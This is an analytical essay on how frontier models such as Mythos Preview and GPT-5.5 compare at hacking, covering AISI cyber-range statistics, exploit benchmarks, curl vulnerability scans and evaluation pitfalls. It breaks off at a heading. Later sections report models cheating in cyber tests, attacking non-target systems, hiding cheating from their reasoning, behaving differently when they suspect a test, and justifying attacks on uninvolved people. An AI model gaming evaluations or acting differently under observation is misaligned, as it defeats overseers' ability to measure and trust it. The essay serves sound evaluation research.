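There seems to be no published explanation for the fall in Mythos Preview's expert score from 73% to 68.6%, but it may reflect five fewer successful attempts. The expert scores from 23 and 30 April all fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each. Of those 105 attempts, 68.6% would be 72 successes. If the set was the same on 13 April, 73% would be 77 successes.

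The set of tasks may not have been the same. AISI has changed the suite over time and also uses parts of it for particular purposes. McFadyen and colleagues analyse 71 tasks, the tests of GPT-5.5 used 95, and by July the full suite had 96. If AISI had added a few hard expert tasks in late April, Mythos Preview's score would have fallen without any change in the model. AISI may also have rerun the old tasks and got slightly different results. The newer checkpoint is unlikely to explain the lower score, since AISI describes that checkpoint's cyber results as stronger and first reported on it in May.

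GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones are just as hard to trace. OpenAI's system card reports one completed attempt, AISI's April report two, and its May report three. Chance could explain these differences. If GPT-5.5 completes the range 20% of the time, ten attempts will produce one, two or three successes about 77% of the time.

AISI may also have tested a different version in May. OpenAI had given AISI two checkpoints before the release, and on 7 May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version that would refuse less often. AISI's May report refers only to "GPT-5.5", but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a line on AISI's chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber. That description is at best a clue, and neither AISI nor OpenAI seems to have confirmed it.

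### What ten attempts can show

Even without these puzzles, ten attempts are too few to rank two models that are fairly close. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

In the results of 13 May on The Last Ones, the newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts. Of the 167,960 possible combinations, 62,120 give one model at least six successes. The probability of a gap at least this large by chance is therefore about 0.37, far above the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use for statistical significance.

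The result on Cooling Tower was 3 successes against 0. There are 1,140 ways to place three successes among 20 attempts, and 240 of them give all three to the same model, so if the models were equally capable, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 0.21. For April's result of 2 against 3, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 1, because any division of five successes between two models gives one of them at least three.

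The May results on both ranges favour Mythos Preview, and it is fair to combine them. An exact test on the combined results gives a probability of about 0.07, which is stronger evidence than either range provides alone but still short of the usual standard. The same numbers apply to the comparison between the newer Mythos checkpoint and the early one, which had also completed The Last Ones three times and never completed Cooling Tower.

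If one model completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, another would have to complete it in 9 of 10 for the difference to be statistically significant on that range alone. A test this small could easily miss a real difference. With 30 attempts each, success rates of 60% and 30% would be enough (p ≈ 0.04). The token cost doesn't seem prohibitive. AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was priced at about five times as much as an Opus model. Thirty such runs with Mythos Preview would cost around $13,000, although AISI would also need staff and computers.

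April's results also don't prove that the models were equal. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10, which gives a range of 7% to 65%. Either model could have been several times as reliable as the other.

The expert tasks involve many more attempts, but the difference between the models is still very uncertain. The margins of ±8.0 and ±8.7 appear to be standard errors, because OpenAI's system card gives a margin of ±15.9 for a similar score, which is about twice as wide, as a 95% interval would be. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 12 points, while GPT-5.5's lead was less than 3 points. The data are compatible with anything from a true lead of 26 points for GPT-5.5 to one of 20 points for Mythos Preview. This calculation ignores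 that both models faced the same tasks, which probably narrows the range somewhat, but AISI would need the results for each task to calculate by how much.

In April, then, "comparable" could only mean that AISI's tests had not distinguished the two models from each other. Both were clearly distinguishable from earlier models, none of which had completed The Last Ones. A single success is enough to prove that a model can complete it.

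### The newer checkpoint

AISI compared GPT-5.5 with an outdated version of Mythos Preview, which was a more basic problem than sample size. It received the newer checkpoint only after its first evaluation.

Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's participants on 7 April, and The Decoder also reports that they received it. AISI's first report, six days after the launch, therefore described a weaker model than the one the participants were already using. Likewise, the comparison on 30 April was between a model that OpenAI had just put on sale and a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had already replaced.

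Epoch AI judged that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The people who called the two models equal were right about the version AISI had tested, but they applied the finding to the version Anthropic was withholding from the public. Schneier's post appeared on 13 May, the same day as AISI's new results.

Those results removed the basis for the claim of parity, but 20 attempts are too few to establish a large lead for Anthropic. Stronger evidence of a lead comes from other tests, including the exploit benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. The clearest new finding was that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, which no other model had done. Both models had previously got stuck on the ordinary computers in that range, so the newer checkpoint must have got past at least those.

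AISI concluded more generally that a notable jump in ability can come without a new release, because a later version of the same model can also change AISI's estimates.

The newer checkpoint also affects how to judge Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 had matched that model, withholding it after 23 April would have had little point, except that GPT-5.5 came with safeguards. With a stronger Mythos Preview, the defenders in Project Glasswing may still have had an advantage, though AISI's results can't show how long it would last.

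### Networks without defenders

A real company would usually be a harder target than The Last Ones. AISI stresses that its ranges had no active defenders and none of the tools that companies use to detect intruders. Models also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm, such as scanning every machine on the network or trying one stolen password after another. A real security team might notice this activity and lock the model out.

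A real attacker also has to get into the network first, perhaps by tricking an employee into giving up a password. AISI's ranges always have a way through because the designers put one there. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists this intentional attack path among the ways The Last Ones differs from the real world. A well-maintained network may have no such path, so a model might search it for days and find nothing.

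For these reasons AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.5. But many organisations have poor security, and for them the results are more worrying. An attacker already inside such a network could leave the model to do work on its own that would take an expert about 20 hours.

AISI also expected undefended ranges to become too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It said it would build ranges with monitoring, automatic detection of suspicious programs and a live response to intrusions. By December it was testing OpenAI's models on a hardened range called Zero Energy.

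### Hacking skill and general progress

AISI sees the new hacking ability as a by-product of broader improvements in reasoning, coding and working without supervision. Anthropic had given much the same explanation for Mythos Preview. If this is right, a developer can end up with a model that hacks well without setting out to build one, and other companies should reach the same level as their general models improve.

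GPT-5.5's results in April fit this view, since two companies had passed the same milestone within weeks of each other. Progress in software engineering also fits it. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that the length of software tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. But this evidence is indirect, because hacking and programming overlap so much that the two trends would probably be similar even if developers were also training their models on security work. A better test would compare models that differ only in whether they had such training, but AISI has not published one.

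The prediction that others would follow has held up. By August, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to offer for download later that month, completed it once in ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Even so, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model intended for public download had completed an attack that no model was known to have completed before April.

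## What pooled benchmarks and real software say about the difference

AISI ran too few attempts to tell whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 performed better. In June 2026 Epoch AI tried to get a clearer answer by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including AISI's, into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development. The evidence on vulnerability discovery comes mainly from people who used the models on real software, and it is harder to interpret.

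### How the index works

Epoch AI adapted its general Capabilities Index, which assumes that a score depends on the ability of the model and the difficulty of the benchmark. In simplified form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores, including those from tests given to only some models. For example, OpenAI runs its internal attack simulations only on its own models, but some of those models have also taken AISI's tests, which links the two sets of results.

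The formula also shows why an easy benchmark can hide a real difference. Suppose one model's ability is one unit higher than another's, and *a* is 1. The two models would score 98.2% and 99.3% on a benchmark whose difficulty is four units below the weaker model's ability, and a few faulty questions could hide that gap. They would score 38% and 62% if the difficulty were halfway between their abilities.

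Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws, Epoch AI suspects there is very little room for improvement above Mythos Preview's score of 0.83. Only crashes caused by the described flaw count, but the instructions do not make this clear, and the best models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts.

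Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview reached its capability level about 7 months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. It came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, so the gap between the two models is roughly three and a half months of progress at the trend rate.

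The two intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence that the models are equal than it seems, because Epoch AI measured both against the same trend line and an error in that line would shift both results in the same direction. It is much more certain that one model leads than how large its lead is.

### Who produced the scores

The index is only as independent as the scores that go into it, and several came from the developers.

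| Benchmark | Who ran the tests or published the scores |
|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks and cyber ranges | AISI |
| ExploitBench | Two academic researchers |
| ExploitGym | Anthropic for Mythos Preview; the academic team for GPT-5.5 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Each developer published its own models' scores |
| SCONE-bench (attacks on cryptocurrency contracts) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges | OpenAI, for its own models |
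| XBOW's website attacks | XBOW |

According to Epoch AI, much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench is the weakest evidence of the four because Epoch AI based its 100% score on Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. ExploitGym and ExploitBench are worth examining more closely because they test both models on the same flaws and are far from saturated.

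### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a hidden flag. A second AI system reads the record of the attempt to check whether the model used the intended flaw.

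Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, compared with 54 for GPT-5.4 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview exploited 66 flaws that GPT-5.5 did not, GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not, and both exploited the other 91. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0002, so this test is large enough to distinguish them, whereas AISI's ten attempts were too few.

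The two models were not tested in quite the same way, however. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests and gave the model an additional file of instructions. It also used only a Claude model as the judge, whereas the academic team used both a Claude and a GPT judge for GPT-5.5 and asked humans to settle disagreements. Experts checked a sample and found that the Claude judge had wrongly accepted two of the 28 attacks that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to remove its lead. The effect of the additional instructions is unknown.

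Mythos Preview's lead is smaller if any route to the flag counts, with 226 flags retrieved against 210 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 used an unintended flaw 90 times, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Some of these were probably flaws in old software that the models recalled, but the models found others while studying the code. GPT-5.5 was also ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes against 12. Wang and colleagues consider success there an especially strong sign of advanced skill.

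These results come from programs with some standard defences switched off. When the testers repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 21. Mythos Preview's total was therefore 2.1 times GPT-5.5's in this more realistic test, up from 1.3 times. OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt when the testers turned them back on, so an ordinary customer could not have achieved any of these results with GPT-5.5.

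### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) found a much larger difference. It tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8 with V8's normal defences switched on. For each flaw, each model received the patch and had three runs of up to 300 turns. The benchmark uses automatic checks instead of an AI judge to record how far the model gets. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one run.

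| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Gains control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| Gets information or control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Redirects the processor to a chosen address | 18 | 1 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley replaced their scaffold with OpenAI's command-line tool. The scaffold therefore made some difference, but far less than the model did.

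Anthropic supplied credits for these tests but had no part in the measurements or their interpretation, so this is more independent evidence than ExploitGym. However, filters may have held GPT-5.5 back, because Lee and Brumley used it through OpenAI's general service and do not mention any relaxed safeguards. The filters evidently did not stop it completely, since it gained control of memory on 13 flaws.

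Mythos Preview also cost more, averaging $204 per run against $51 for GPT-5.5. The same money would buy four times as many GPT-5.5 runs, which might have helped it somewhat. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget alone would close the gap, because the weaker models did not usually fail by running out of turns.

Together, the two benchmarks support Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development. But both give the model the flaw's location, so neither was designed to measure how well a model finds flaws.

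### More vulnerabilities and more money

Epoch AI wrote in June that no unsaturated benchmark measured the ability to find vulnerabilities in source code. That may have been slightly too strong, since *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) had appeared in May with 344 bug-hunting tasks in V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Epoch AI did not include it in the index and considered an internal Anthropic test the nearest equivalent to such a benchmark. In that test, Mythos Preview found a way to crash the target 76.7% of the time, and the later Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. Epoch AI gives no score for an OpenAI model.

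Epoch AI used public vulnerability records, known as CVEs, to count the vulnerabilities rated High or Critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.62 times the baseline in May. The true increase was probably larger, because a vulnerability can take weeks to enter the records.

This spike coincided with the release of Mythos Preview but also with a surge in spending, so the count alone can't show whether the new model is better than the old one. The Glasswing partners had Anthropic's credits to spend, and OpenAI had its own defensive programme, Daybreak. Suppose a company spent $10,000 a month on scanning and found 10 serious flaws a month, then spent $50,000 a month and found 36. Its count would have risen by 260%, but it would be finding fewer flaws per dollar.

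A fixed-budget comparison could measure the difference between models on real software. Testers would choose several large programs and spend the same amount running Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and an older model on identical copies. The models would have to work separately, because otherwise whichever went first would get credit for the easiest flaws. The programs' maintainers would then judge the reports without knowing which model had written them, and the testers would count the confirmed flaws, their severity and the hours the maintainers spent on false alarms. Repeating this at several budgets would show whether an advantage disappears once a cheaper model has more time.

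### XBOW's test

The closest public approximation comes from XBOW, where ten experts tested Mythos Preview, partly on open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities (Ziegler, 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*). A model passed only if it found a working exploit for the vulnerability within 80 actions, so the test measures discovery and exploitation together.

Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 out of 100, a 42% reduction would mean Mythos Preview missed 29. The difference from GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW allowed each model the same number of actions, but Mythos Preview was far more precise for the amount of text it generated.

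When XBOW adjusted for running cost, Mythos Preview was not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks, and XBOW concluded that running another model for longer could give more accurate results for less money. Ziegler thinks it is often better to let GPT-5.5 run for as long as it needs. Attackers, and defenders with a fixed budget, care most about this comparison. However, it covers only one company's tests of websites, and the costs are estimates.

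XBOW also found that Mythos Preview rejected false alarms better than many earlier models but tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. When XBOW asked whether particular commands were safe to run against a live website, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

XBOW sells penetration tests of live websites, so it benefits from its conclusion that a model needs a system like XBOW's around it. It has less reason to favour one model over another, since it uses several.

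### What the partners reported

The strongest evidence for Mythos Preview comes from Mozilla, which judged the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, according to *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* by Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Fixes had already risen to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla had a new scanning system and Opus 4.6. Wiblin attributes roughly 230 to 270 of April's fixes to Mythos Preview working within that system.

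This is better evidence than the totals for 21 organisations because it includes a period with the scaffold but without the new model. It suggests that the scaffold and the new model both mattered a great deal. It still isn't a fixed-budget test, since Mozilla may have run many more scans in April than in March.

Wiblin had an interest in defending his alarm about Mythos Preview, but he withdrew part of it. In April he had said the model could break into almost any computer on Earth. He no longer stood by that, partly because the model might not be able to chain enough flaws together to do so.

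Other partners were positive but less specific. Palo Alto Networks reported that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but its praise also covered OpenAI's models. Cloudflare noted that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms and could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped the company decide which of those flaws to fix. Amazon Web Services called the model better than its predecessors. The security company Tenable spent more than 500 hours on tests. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* concludes that the model strengthens a good security programme but cannot run one without a suitable scaffold and expert oversight.

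None of these companies is neutral, since all had reason to want to keep Anthropic's free credits and early access. Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Tenable also sell security products, and demand for those products grows when customers worry about AI attacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Their reports are credible evidence that the model is useful, but they provide little evidence of how much better it is than GPT-5.5.

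### Recognising a flaw and finding it

Sceptics mainly argue that earlier models could have found the same flaws. AISLE, a startup that sells an AI code scanner, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If so, Mythos Preview's discoveries might be due more to Anthropic's effort than to the model.

Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 6,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises that flaw 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. The model looks excellent if it is shown only the flawed function, but on the whole program it produces about 300 false alarms and probably one correct report, which someone then has to pick out. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%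 would produce about six false alarms.

AISLE's claim therefore needs a second test, in which the same small models search complete programs and the testers count every false alarm. The same standard should apply to Anthropic. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the published examples are representative.

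A model that can write exploits can use them to check its own findings. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. Better exploit development could therefore make vulnerabilities cheaper for defenders to find, even if the model notices no more suspicious code than its predecessors.

AISLE still had a good argument that did not depend on small models. Its commercial scanner was finding previously unknown flaws in complete programs, and curl's maintainers were confirming them.

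### A year of scans on curl

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gave the most sceptical account of Mythos Preview. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that someone with access to the model scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code for him. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and the other an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

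Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He could compare it with AISLE's scanner, OpenAI's Codex Security and Zeropath, which had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the arrival of large numbers of good AI-assisted reports to around March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He sells support for curl, so he has an interest in its reputation for security, but he has no obvious stake in which AI company is ahead.

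Stenberg acknowledged that the comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage because earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws. Epoch AI went further and took the result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

Later events make that reading doubtful. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. AISLE credited itself with six of these and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with one each, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. The May scan had left many vulnerabilities for others to find. But the others had also searched harder, since AISLE (2026) reports that Stenberg's post set off a wave of research on curl.

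Much the same happened in August. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then submitted 29 reports, and within days curl's team confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as proof that a specialised system can beat a frontier developer's. Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE's scan, so AISLE could not have chosen the comparison after seeing the outcome. But Fort works for AISLE, which sells the scanner, and he does not report the budget for any of the three systems.

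On 15 September an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner, the company's new service for open-source projects, reported a much more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server run code on a curl user's machine. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) says that curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021, and that the team brought its next release forward to fix this one. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely because it required many specific conditions. Neither Mythos nor AISLE's scanner had reported the flaw in August, which shows that a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

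By November, AISLE's work had led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual had ever found and clearly more than the AI developers' own tools had found. Anthropic, however, had found the worst flaw of the year. Without knowing the budgets, we can't tell which system is better at finding flaws, let alone which underlying model is.

The last batch of reports does provide evidence on Epoch AI's more specific suggestion that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. On 5 November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 described real problems, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, and curl had recently raised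 its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, the result fits XBOW's experience in the spring, when the findings were also mostly real but overstated in importance.

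## Why results for two models may not be comparable

Unreported budgets made the curl scans hard to compare. Controlled tests have a milder form of this problem, because a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and those conditions can favour one model over another.

### Token budgets

A low token cap pushes scores down. This used to matter little, because older models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, dates the change to November 2025. The two organisations tested models released before and during that month on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of command and reply. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks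 were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million.

AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A low cap can therefore hide a gap between two models. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A second model that also starts at 5% but gains one point per doubling would end just below 10%. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would call the two models equal, although the first would succeed about three times as often with 50 million.

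In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measured how the token cap affects time horizons. When it raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The gap between them grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio grew only from about 3 to 3.5, so most of the increase was common to both.

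The token cap also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher cap of 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at the lower cap.

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens needed grow with the time a person needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that separate the best models. For example, no model completed The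 Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A high token cap can also hide a difference between two models. For example, GPT-5.5's one shortfall against Mythos Preview on the six longest tasks disappeared when AISI removed its 2.5-million-token cap. AISI keeps the cap for its horizon estimates because without it the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

A model's score can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use, so the remedy is to test at several token budgets and publish the score at each. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's short tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably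 because the range was too hard for it. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had also levelled off, probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

Cost is a weak reason to test only at a low token cap. In the March study, AISI's attempts of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost $4,750 per model, though testing a model as expensive as Mythos Preview would cost several times more.

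Two models with the same token cap can cost different amounts to run. Irregular proposes comparing models by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that costs $60 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time costs $200 per success. A model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $100 per success, so an attacker with plenty of time might prefer it despite its lower score.

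### Scaffolds, answers and tasks

A poor scaffold lowers a model's score, and a scaffold may suit one developer's models better than another's. AISI and Irregular could not determine exactly how much of the benefit from larger budgets came from the scaffold and how much from the model. In ExploitBench, changing the scaffold raised GPT-5.5's number of complete exploits from zero to one.

Testing two models in the same scaffold keeps the conditions equal but may understate what one of them can do. Testing each model in its developer's own tool is closer to what customers use, but it compares two products, and the weaker model may score higher because its tool is better. Testers who have the resources should run both tests and publish both results.

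Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing more than one answer raised a model's performance by 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. AISI's short tasks allow repeated answers, so a tester who accepted only one might report a lower score for the same model. The difference may be smaller in hacking tasks, where a model can often recognise the flag when it finds it.

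The choice of tasks can change how models rank. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A small set of tasks could by chance include many of these, so testers should publish results for each task where doing so wouldn't give away the answers.

### Safeguards on or off

A test with safeguards off measures what a model can do, while a test with them on measures what a customer can get it to do and usually produces a lower score. If a tester removes the safeguards from only one of two models, the comparison is biased against the model that still has them. This may have biased ExploitBench's results against GPT-5.5.

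A score with safeguards off, such as AISI's, overstates what most of the public can do with the model. But a determined attacker with a working jailbreak can recover some of the ability that safeguards block, so a score with safeguards on is too low for that attacker. Together, the two scores give a range for what different users can do with the model.

Turning safeguards "off" can also mean different things. A developer can disconnect its classifiers, but refusal training is part of the model itself, so the model may still refuse tasks and therefore fail them. If a model refuses 10 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 60 of the other 90, its success rate is 60% with refusals counted and 67% without them. AISI received a less restrictive checkpoint of GPT-5.5, which reduces the error from refusals. A tester without such a checkpoint can at least count refusals separately.

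### Cheating

Successful cheating pushes scores up. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests without being prompted to. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target.

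To detect cheating, AISI had another AI model read the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning and the actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor still misses some cases, so its cheating rates are minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

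| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating, and it thinks the way a developer trains a model matters more.

These rates are high enough to matter in a close comparison. In the worst case, every detected attempt would have gone unnoticed and turned a failure into a success. GPT-5.5's overall score would then be too high by 11.4 points and Mythos Preview's by 7.8. That 3.6-point bias in GPT-5.5's favour would be larger than its 2.8-point lead on AISI's expert tasks.

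Cheating probably has little effect on AISI's published scores, because its staff read the transcripts behind them and AISI knows of no successful cheating that remains in the results. Other testers may have more trouble with cheating. According to AISI, it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is no easy substitute for checking for cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its monitor may have missed more cheating by those two than by the others. Comparing cheating rates fairly requires equal access to each model's reasoning.

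Testers who find cheating must decide how to score it. If a model succeeds without cheating in 60 of 100 attempts, succeeds by cheating in 10 and fails in 30, its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure and 67% if the tester drops those 10 attempts. None of these scores is fully satisfactory, because the model might have solved some of the 10 without cheating. The best correction is to remove the shortcut and run those attempts again.

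### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented results from its tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example when it has an opportunity to break a rule. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported the 96% figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

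This finding does not mean that Mythos 5.2's cyber scores are wrong. The model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases, but considering this need not change what it does. A capture-the-flag task is also openly an exercise, so it is unsurprising that a model recognises it as one. The score would be too low only if the model deliberately held back, and the 96% figure is not evidence that it did.

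Tests of what a model chooses to do give more reason to worry. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put several models through simulated hacking exercises that gave them the chance to attack uninvolved people. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but the AISI researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of some comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

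Simulations can also overstate a model's willingness to attack. Mythos 5 often justified an attack by stating, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. A model that attacks more freely when it takes its targets to be simulated would seem more willing to attack in a cyber range than in actual use, although its skill would be the same.

Testers can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on knowing it is being tested by giving it the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it.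 This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, the difference testers find between these models will depend heavily on whether they include such a line.

Developers could publish measurements of how awareness of being tested affects their models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the card for giving little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

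More realistic tests would help too, but they are hard to build. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in its own sandbox, and the agent identified AISI by name despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

### The incident of July 2026

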